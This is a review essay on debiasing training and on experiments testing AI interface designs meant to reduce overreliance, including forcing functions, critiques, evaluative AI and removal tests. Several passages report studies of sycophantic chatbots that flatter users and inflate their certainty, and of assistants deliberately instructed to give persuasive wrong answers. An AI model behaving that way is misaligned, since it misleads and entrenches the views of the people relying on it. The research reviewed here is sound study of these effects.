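Debiasing training is for people who will have to prompt themselves because no one else will be there to do it, and its early results were discouraging. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes findings from the 1980s onwards in which even trained experts, including doctors and estate agents, made no better decisions when the problem and the setting were new. Daniel Kahneman thought that long training might teach people to reason when something cues them to, but that those cues are missing in everyday life, and "in the heat of argument, the rules go out the window".

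In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) got better results from a single session. In two experiments, people either played a computer game or watched an instructional video about three biases. Immediately afterwards, the games had reduced each bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. Two months or more later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. These percentages compare people with their own scores before training, so some of the improvement could come from having already taken a similar test. The games' advantage over the videos is still informative, because the games gave players practice and personal feedback, whereas the videos mostly explained the biases.

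In one of the games, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player is an amateur detective looking for a neighbour. Players make decisions that tend to bring out confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks. After each episode, experts explain the biases, and players learn how biased their own decisions were and work through practice problems. In one problem, a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour has turned out well, and the player must find out whether the honey was the reason. The better test is to replace the honey with sugar and keep everything else the same, but many people would bake another cake with honey.

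Business students at HEC Paris later played this game for 80 to 100 minutes in a field study by Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. As part of an ordinary course, they also decided whether a motor-racing team should enter a race, in a case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Racing looked like the profitable choice, and a graph of past engine failures showed no clear link with temperature. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the game, and different staff ran the two.

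Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, which was the inferior choice, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 25. The paper describes trained students as 29% less likely to make the inferior choice, but these rates give a relative reduction of 19%, which is also the figure in the abstract on the journal's site.

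This is much closer to a removal test than the prompt studies are, since the training was over and the problem was new. It has several weaknesses all the same:

- **Assignment.** Students picked their own session times, so chance didn't decide who trained before the case. The trained group scored somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking. Allowing for this and for grades left the result standing, and so did comparing only students who played within a few days of the case.
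- **Comparison.** The untrained students had done nothing in place of the game. The study can't show whether lessons on bias are better than spending the same hour and a half on other business cases.
- **Durability.** Of students trained at least 43 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race, against 56.8% of those trained within the previous 11 days. The difference could be chance, but there were only 57 students in the long-delay group, and their nine-point advantage over untrained students could be chance as well.
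- **Discrimination.** Withdrawing was the right answer. Without a matching case in which the team should race, nobody can tell whether the game taught students to recognise bad evidence or to distrust the attractive option.

Sellier and colleagues checked whether training had just made students cautious. Trained students were less confident, but confidence didn't account for their choices. In their written justifications, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average against 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. If these justifications reflect how the students decided, and weren't made up afterwards, the training worked less by getting them to think of the opposite than by stopping them from coming up with so much support for their first idea.

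Few other studies have tested whether the effects of debiasing last and carry over to new situations. A 2021 systematic review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found only twelve studies that had tested people at least two weeks later, most of them studies of training games, and only one that adequately tested transfer to a different task. The lasting effects were mostly positive, but the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to conclude that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

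### Cognitive forcing in medicine

Doctors have a strong reason to want this kind of training because a missed diagnosis can kill. In 2003 Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, proposed teaching them "cognitive forcing strategies". Doctors would learn which situations tend to produce which errors, and deliberately apply a rule to counter the likely error in those situations. For example, people who find one fracture on an X-ray tend to stop looking, so the doctor always searches for a second.

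Croskerry's cognitive forcing strategies depend on the doctor remembering to use them. Designers of AI interfaces later used the name "cognitive forcing" for features that interrupt users automatically. The failure of one is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the other works.

Cognitive forcing strategies for doctors have done poorly in controlled trials. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught them to senior medical students during an emergency medicine rotation, covering the tendency to stop searching after a first finding and the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes readily to mind. When the students later worked through test cases on a computer, they made about as many of these errors as students without the training.

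One likely reason is that doctors have to recognise a risky situation while in it before they can use the strategy, and a biased judgment doesn't feel different from a sound one. This is Kahneman's objection about missing cues. But the racing case offered no cues either, and training seems to have helped there, so missing cues can't be the whole explanation. The game gave more practice and more personal feedback than a typical lesson on bias, which may account for some of the difference.

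### Knowing the bias or knowing the subject

Another possible reason is that the students lacked medical knowledge. A rule to look for a second fracture is of little use to someone who wouldn't recognise one. In a randomised experiment, Mamede and colleagues (2020) had doctors in training study the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike. These doctors were later less likely to be misled by a disease they had recently come across, although the teaching didn't cover the bias itself.

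General subject knowledge does not protect people from biased judgment. The estate agents and market analysts were biased despite knowing their business, as were the car experts, who had the Opel in front of them. In the racing case, students with higher grades or better admission test scores were not significantly more likely to withdraw. Mamede and colleagues taught which details separate the right answer from a tempting wrong one. This knowledge is narrower than expertise, and it is what a person needs for discrimination.

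Schwarz and colleagues argue that trying harder helps people who already have a suitable strategy for the task, while others "just do the wrong thing with more gusto". The café owner could learn about anchoring and confirmation bias and still take 20% off her total. For mistakes like hers, an assistant that explains percentages will probably help more than one that teaches the names of biases.

The balance may differ for decisions like the one in the racing case, where students had all the information and needed only to look at the second graph. The missing step was to keep searching, which general training in how to test an idea could plausibly teach.

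## Experiments that make people think before accepting AI advice

Researchers have tested cognitive forcing functions in AI interfaces mostly as a remedy for overreliance. Two papers from 2026 show how strong overreliance can be.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Two thirds could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short rationale.

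People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Having the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

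The researchers fixed how often the assistant was wrong, so these figures describe only what people do with a wrong answer. Even with an assistant that was wrong half the time, people scored slightly higher on average than those without it (about 51% against 46%). Assuming people behaved the same way with a less accurate assistant, it would have lowered their scores only if it was right less than about 36% of the time.

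People's checking still added little. They rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones. By the formula for joint accuracy, this checking would beat accepting every answer only if the assistant was right less than about 73% of the time. That estimate generously assumes that every rejected wrong answer led to a right one.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied an earlier step, in which people decide whether they know enough to answer. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, and they chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong.

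In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In the three later experiments, accuracy among people with no money at stake fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Whether people had to ask for the advice made little difference, as "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1% when it appeared on screen automatically.

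The AI in these experiments was almost never right, so participants would have done best to ignore it completely, and the results can't show whether people also reject correct advice. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree with an AI that is usually right. Three newer models they tried often got the film questions right, though all three failed the hardest one.

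### The first test of forcing functions

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine, into an AI interface. Their 199 online participants looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar, each from a list of about ten.

The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice, and suggested replacing an ingredient that had few.

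Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, along with an explanation that estimated how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One version of this interface also stated how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The remaining participants got the same suggestion and explanation through one of three forcing functions:

- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
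- **Update:** participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate from the first two rows, and Buçinca and colleagues did not report it.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
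|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing functions cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. Yet when the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function still did far worse than people with no AI, and their accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. Losses on the meals the AI got right seem to have mostly offset the gains on the meals it got wrong. The loss per meal was about 5 points, against a gain of 19, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

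If those rates held for other assistants, forcing functions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would lower accuracy by two to three percentage points. This calculation is rough, because small errors in the published averages could make the 5-point loss much bigger or eliminate it. But it is a reason to doubt that a forcing function that helps with a weak model will also help with a strong one.

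Choosing the right replacement as well was much harder. When the AI was wrong, only 3% of people given explanations and 9% of those given forcing functions got both choices right, compared with 18% of people without AI. The share who followed the AI's wrong advice on both choices fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another. A 30-second delay seemed to do about as well as making people answer first, though the groups were too small to rule out a real difference.

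### Who benefits, and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike forcing functions, the interfaces that made them think. Participants did rate these interfaces as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a 5-point scale). They also trusted them a little less and were less keen to use them again, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

People who liked and trusted their interface more did worse when the AI was wrong, which is the stronger evidence for a trade-off. But the interface may be only part of the reason, since someone who trusts AI in general would probably rate any of these designs highly and also follow the AI's mistakes.

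The researchers also asked participants four questions about need for cognition, a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking, and split them into a high and a low half. They concluded that forcing functions mainly benefited the high half, and warned that such designs could widen the gap, since that half was already better at the task.

How much more the high-scoring half gained than the low-scoring half depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of high scorers who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. The share of low scorers who did so rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both halves clearly improved at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, so there is little sign of a widening gap on this measure.

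People who scored high on enjoyment of effortful thinking trusted the forcing functions less than the plain explanations and were less willing to use them, while low scorers rated the two about the same. If that holds more widely, designers could use stricter forcing functions for low scorers without annoying them more, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest. They also suggest saving forcing functions for the few decisions where they are likely to help most, which would reduce the annoyance for everyone.

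### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, doubt that people need to be forced to think before accepting AI advice. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, so people will check only if checking is easy or the stakes are high.

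On this view, explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them was nearly as much work as doing the task. Someone who has to verify an AI's calorie estimate for every ingredient might as well estimate the whole meal themselves. Forcing functions make people do more of this checking, whereas a better explanation could make the checking easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

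In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts, because tracing a line is far easier than solving a maze that size. Overall accuracy also rose, so people gained more by catching mistakes than they lost by rejecting correct advice. In later experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow (a highlighted route is easier than a list such as "left, up, right"). It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

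An assistant could similarly help the café owner by adding to its answer of £200 that £200 plus 20% is £240, which she could check in seconds. But the maze explanations were unusual because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave's assistant did this, and people followed about four in five of its wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that incentives and feedback together can help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones. They paid one group 20 cents for each correct answer, with an entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, and 7.8% of the right ones, compared with 12.4%. If we again assume that people corrected every wrong answer they rejected,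 this group's checking would improve accuracy as long as the assistant was right less than about 84% of the time, compared with 62% for the comparison group.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and an everyday assistant often can't tell users which answers were wrong. Money alone had less effect in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and charged nothing for "I don't know". In the experiment that reminded people of these rules before every question, people who could consult the AI still said "I don't know" only 8% of the time and were right only 16% of the time, so they lost money by answering.

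Effort can't explain that, because declining to answer takes no effort. People probably thought the AI was right, so checking would have seemed pointless however easy it was. Making checking easier or more rewarding helps people who already suspect an answer might be wrong.

### Partial explanations

A forcing function can also show people only part of the AI's explanation and leave them to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, reports that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, but that complete solutions reduced this reliance even more.

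This fits poorly with the idea that extra thinking is what protects people. It fits the maze results better, because leaving out part of a solution makes the answer harder to check. Filling in the missing part might still be useful practice, but a measure of overreliance wouldn't show that.

### Forcing functions for AI-written plans

Most of these experiments use questions with a single right answer. People now also ask AI for long documents, and some assistants present a plan before they start. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions help people spot a bad plan.

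In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or some irrelevant steps. The drafts carried the same errors. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through a forcing function if their group had one, then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

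One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption the AI had made there, with multiple-choice options to help. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered what-if questions accepted the most. Only that difference was statistically significant, so comparing these groups with the group that did no exercise doesn't establish that either exercise reduced overreliance. There was also no sign that looking for assumptions made people reject good work. That group wrongly criticised the fewest error-free drafts, and the group with no exercise criticised the most, though these differences could also be chance.

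A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. It found that people who looked for assumptions were significantly less likely to give accurate feedback than people given no exercise, and it reversed the order of all four groups. It also indicated that people were more accurate on tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw figures showed the opposite. This pattern would appear if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong feedback instead of right feedback, in which case looking for assumptions did help.

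Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either one, but doing both didn't make their feedback significantly more accurate than doing one or none. In separate interviews with 12 people, half preferred looking for assumptions. One person who preferred no exercise complained that the what-if questions interrupted their thinking.

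### Null results and untested uses

Forcing functions have also failed where mistakes are serious. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition, which supports Buçinca and colleagues' worry that forcing functions help these people less.

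*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, reports that some researchers have found forcing functions can even make people defer to automation more. It links this to alert fatigue among doctors, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Users could easily start to ignore an exercise that appears after every answer, and an experiment with a few dozen questions may be too short to show this.

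The same paper mentions forcing functions designed to counter language models' factual errors. These have users read the material first, highlight parts of it, or form their own view. Most evidence for forcing functions still comes from studies of single decisions, and *AI Watchdog* found no test of them against manipulation in longer conversations. In a conversation, the user can ask follow-up questions and the assistant can argue back, so a pause before the first answer may matter less.

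### What a fall in overreliance can show

When a forcing function built into the assistant, such as a pause, helps someone catch a mistake, they may have developed a habit of checking, or they may go back to accepting everything once the pause is removed. Overreliance would fall by the same amount in either case while the pause is in place, so researchers can only distinguish the two by removing it and testing users again.

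Two of the studies come close to testing whether people get better at solving problems without AI. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants attempted one puzzle, at a random point, without the assistant. Those who received money and feedback solved it 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. But the money was still on offer for that puzzle, so they may just have tried harder. The experiment also had no group that had practised without AI.

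Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned each participant two of nine designs, to be used one after the other, and did not report three of the nine. Some participants must therefore have used a forcing function first and then no AI, but random assignment would put only about nine people in that group, far too few to show whether they had learned anything.

Experiments that measure reliance on AI well can still teach participants little. In the maze studies, participants weren't told during the main task whether their answers were right, because the researchers didn't want participants' opinion of the AI to change. This kept such changes from affecting the measure of overreliance, but people have little chance to learn from mistakes they never find out about.

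The designs might also rank differently in a removal test. Making people answer first and making them wait 30 seconds reduced overreliance by similar amounts. But people who answer first have to attempt every problem, which the experiments on guessing suggest could help them learn. People who wait can do so without thinking about the problem. The highlighted route in the mazes could also do poorly in a removal test, because it makes the AI's mistakes easy to see without giving people much practice at solving a maze.

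## Assistants that argue the other side or ask for reasons

A pause gives people time to doubt an answer but no particular reason to doubt it. In other designs, the assistant challenges users by arguing against their judgment, asking them to argue against it themselves, or setting out the evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

Suppose a manager is choosing someone to lead a customer-support team. Asha gave an excellent interview, has led a team for one year, and scored 62 out of 100 on a test with real support cases. Ben was nervous in his interview, has led teams for four years, and scored 81. The manager tells an AI assistant that she plans to hire Asha because Asha came across so well.

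An assistant that gives counterarguments might reply, "You favour Asha, but there is a strong case for Ben. He scored 19 points higher on the test cases and has led teams for three years longer." A language model plays a similar devil's advocate in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026). It is told to name the applicant a group prefers and argue for a rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts.

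An assistant that asks for counterarguments might reply, "If you hired Asha and regretted it within a year, what would be the most likely reason? Does anything in her application already point to it?" The manager then has to notice the test score herself.

An assistant that sets out the evidence might reply, "Asha had an excellent interview, but she scored lower on the test and has led a team for only one year. Ben scored higher and has led teams for four years, but he was nervous in his interview. Which of these matter most in this job?" The manager no longer has to find the evidence, but she still has to decide how much each point matters.

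Any of these replies could change her mind, but the change may not be an improvement. If the job is mostly calming angry customers, the interview might be a better guide than the test.

### When the assistant argues back

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested counterarguments on 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and saw an AI model's prediction, and then the group discussed the case by text chat.

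In most groups, a separate language model joined the chat as devil's advocate, challenging either the group's majority view or the AI's prediction. For either target, some versions posted three critical questions at the start, while others replied throughout the chat, but only when someone argued for the position they were challenging.

Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that kept replying and challenged the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, and it barely reached significance (p = 0.047). With four comparisons, at least one such result would appear by chance almost a fifth of the time even if none of the versions worked. No version clearly stopped groups from following the AI when it was wrong.

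Challenging the majority had no clear effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments may not have been convincing, since people who hold a minority view tend to be more persuasive than people playing a role. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system that uses real dissent. A group member who disagrees can send objections to the AI privately, and the AI works them into its own messages without revealing who sent them.

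The 2024 experiment used GPT-3.5, which sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it. Current models would argue better, but that only helps when the judgment they argue against is wrong.

Critiques can also appear beside an AI's suggestions without any conversation. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) calls an AI in this role a "provocateur". In *It makes you think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues tested the idea on 24 people who were shortlisting either charities for grants or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options, and half the participants saw a short critique next to each criterion. One critique was that a more detailed proposal doesn't guarantee a successful project.

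While thinking aloud, people who saw critiques raised points they might otherwise have missed. One realised that new charities might not have had the chance to build a track record. But the critiques did not significantly affect how varied the shortlists were or overall scores for reflective thinking. Each group had only 12 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

One result was the opposite of what critiques are meant to achieve. People who saw critiques agreed less that "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong" (3.1 against 4.1 on a 5-point scale). This was one of 14 questions, so the difference may be chance, or people may have felt less need to check suggestions that the AI had already criticised.

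Users can ask for a critique. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) put that question to ChatGPT after it had answered. In one case, ChatGPT had described "too much choice", the idea that having more options makes people less satisfied or less likely to choose at all, as well established. When asked whether it could be wrong, it brought up the controversy over the effect. An analysis of 50 experiments found an average effect close to zero.

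This is easy to try, but Hills demonstrated it on chatbots, not on people making decisions. The chatbots' answers in the examples also had something wrong or missing. If the question raises equally persuasive doubts about sound answers, people will reject more right answers as well as correct more wrong ones.

### When the assistant asks

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some people got an AI's explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning, some got similar information as a question, and some got no feedback. Those who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than either other group.

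The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the result can't show whether questions protect people from an AI's mistakes. A question based on a wrong analysis could mislead people just as a statement could. The question also supplied the relevant information, so it gave more help than the assistant gives the manager by asking why she might regret hiring Asha. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, recommends the technique for reducing overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

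*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a longer exchange that combines questions with counterarguments. Its 153 participants predicted whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. People using the discussion system first entered how much each part of the application, such as grades or the personal statement, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. They then saw the AI's figures, and the assistant invited them to discuss the biggest disagreements. A second group predicted first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation, while a third worked alone.

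The researchers chose hard cases, on which the AI was right half the time. People who discussed the cases were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those given ordinary explanations. They followed 47% of the AI's wrong predictions, while the explanation group followed 65%. They also rejected 32% of its right predictions, compared with 29% for the explanation group, but that difference could be chance. Their advantage over people working alone was not significant.

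If those rates held with a more accurate AI, discussion would beat ordinary explanations until the AI was right about 86% of the time. This estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the three-point difference in how often people rejected right answers. Discussion was also slow, with a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 33 for an ordinary explanation. Each additional right decision took around 45 extra minutes.

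Discussion did help some people find a fault in the AI itself. Its training data had biased it towards applicants from the United States, and 15 of the 48 people who discussed cases with it noticed this bias. Accuracy in this group also seemed to rise over the four cases (p = 0.051). This might be a sign of learning, but the assistant was present throughout.

### Evidence without a recommendation

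Tim Miller proposed a different approach, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An ordinary decision aid recommends an answer and gives reasons for it. An evaluative one may help rule out unlikely options, but the user decides which of the rest to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures how strongly each fact supports an option. For an option *h* and a fact *x*, the weight of evidence is

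woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are in good locations, compared with 20% of other houses. A good location is three times as likely if a house is expensive. The weight of this evidence is the logarithm of 3, which is positive, so a good location counts as evidence that the house is expensive. A ratio below 1 would give a negative weight, which would count as evidence against it. This decision aid shows the separate weights for every option and leaves the user to decide, whereas an ordinary one would add up the weights and recommend the option with the highest total.

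In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices. The AI was wrong about half the houses.

| | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
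| **Graduate admissions (Ma and colleagues)** | | |
| Recommendation with explanation | 65% | 29% |
| Discussion | 47% | 32% |
| **House prices (Le and colleagues)** | | |
| Recommendation with evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the AI's answer, answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on every option | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points, whether people saw evidence on one price or all three. But people who saw evidence on only one price also disagreed with many more right answers, partly because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was for. Showing evidence on all three prices avoided much of this extra disagreement. It also slightly improved people's probability estimates and took them no longer than a recommendation did.

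At the rates in the table, showing evidence on every option would beat giving a recommendation only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. This estimate favours showing evidence, because it assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one. Evidence can also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up, everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices got one house wrong because the evidence favoured the wrong price.

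Unlike the study by Le and colleagues, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included a group without AI. In that experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Some worked alone, and the rest had one of four kinds of AI help. In the evaluative version, people clicked buttons to see the evidence for and against.

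Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. People using the evaluative version had the worst average, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for those given a bare recommendation. The differences among the five groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI makes decisions worse, but it gives no evidence of a benefit either.

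The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. Kornowicz's participants had to ask for the evidence, and only 63% looked at it for every stranger. The AI was also right about 75% of the time, so hiding its recommendation withheld more good advice than it did in the house-price experiment.

When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those who worked alone mentioned about three of the strangers' characteristics on average, while those using the evaluative version mentioned 1.6. The people using the evaluative version may have relied on the AI's analysis instead of doing their own, although some may have described the AI's evidence rather than the facts behind it.

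### Who writes the counterarguments

The original consider-the-opposite experiments mostly had people find their own objections. An assistant that writes the objections for them removes the difficulty that made long lists backfire, but it also removes the practice of thinking of objections. If the manager reads that Ben scored 19 points higher, she may make a better decision about this job without becoming any more likely to look for such evidence the next time she hires someone.

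If the manager looks hard for reasons not to hire Asha and finds none, that is some evidence that Asha is a good choice, though people can read too much into how hard it is to find reasons. A fluent assistant can produce five objections to almost any decision. Because longer lists are more persuasive than shorter ones when someone else has written them, the assistant could easily talk the manager out of a good judgment.

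None of these experiments separates the effect of having an objection from that of producing it. Danry and colleagues came closest by comparing questions with statements, but the AI supplied the content in both. The study of retracted misinformation did compare writing arguments with reading supplied ones, but it aimed to weaken a particular false belief, not to make people better at finding objections.

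A cleaner test would have one group write objections and give each person in a second group a list written by someone in the first. Both groups would have the same objections, but only the first would have practised finding them. A removal test on a mix of new decisions could then show whether this practice made people better at telling sound decisions from faulty ones.

AI-written challenges may still teach something. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations in which the AI predicts a person's likely answer and shows how its own reasoning differs. These improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. For the manager, the assistant might point out that people often choose the candidate who interviews best, then explain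 why the test cases are a better guide to this job. She could use that reasoning again, unlike the fact that Ben scored 81, which helps only with this decision.

### Assistants that agree

An assistant that responds to the user's arguments may give way to them. Ma and colleagues' system revised its estimate after each exchange by taking a weighted average of its own figure and the user's. The AI's figure got more weight when the AI was more certain, and the user's got more when the system rated the user's argument as stronger. With equal weights, if the AI estimated that an applicant's grades added 13 points to the chance of admission and the user estimated that they subtracted 5, the AI would move to +4.

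Updating the AI's opinion in response to what users say is reasonable if the system can recognise a good argument, but otherwise it rewards persistence. Nineteen of the 48 users said the updates made them feel listened to and respected. One wondered whether the AI had really changed its opinion because of what he said or was just programmed to respond that way.

Researchers call an assistant "sycophantic" if it agrees with or flatters users too readily. Such an assistant might tell the manager, "Trust your instincts. Asha's people skills are exactly what this team needs." In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the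 right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher and were more willing to use the AI again.

Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people (*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, 2025). Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the challenging one was highly biased.

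Conflicts and political opinions have no answer key, so becoming more certain about them isn't necessarily a mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a puzzle that does have one. People tried to work out the hidden rule behind a sequence of numbers with help from an AI. A chatbot with its ordinary settings hindered them and inflated their confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People who instead saw random examples that fitted the true rule discovered it five times as often.

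These preferences are a problem for anyone building a more challenging assistant. Ma and colleagues' participants trusted the AI less after discussing cases with it, and the most accurate groups in Chiang and colleagues' experiment rated their own performance lowest.

But an assistant may not have to be unpleasant to be useful. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. An assistant could therefore acknowledge that Asha's interview was impressive and still mention the test scores.

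## Laboratory experiments that take the assistant away

Most of the AI experiments so far measured people while they could still see the AI's advice. A smaller number use a removal test. Some of these study an ordinary assistant that answers whatever people ask, and they show how much harm more careful designs need to prevent.

### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people, in sessions of about 15 minutes. In the first, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems, ranging from one-step problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step problems. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared and everyone did the last three problems alone. Both groups could skip problems and saw the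 correct solution whenever they got one wrong. Nobody's pay depended on their answers.

On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% versus 11%).

Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to compare only people who could do basic fractions. But someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this filter by copying the AI's answers. The filter and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the extreme case where everyone excluded would have scored zero on the test, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

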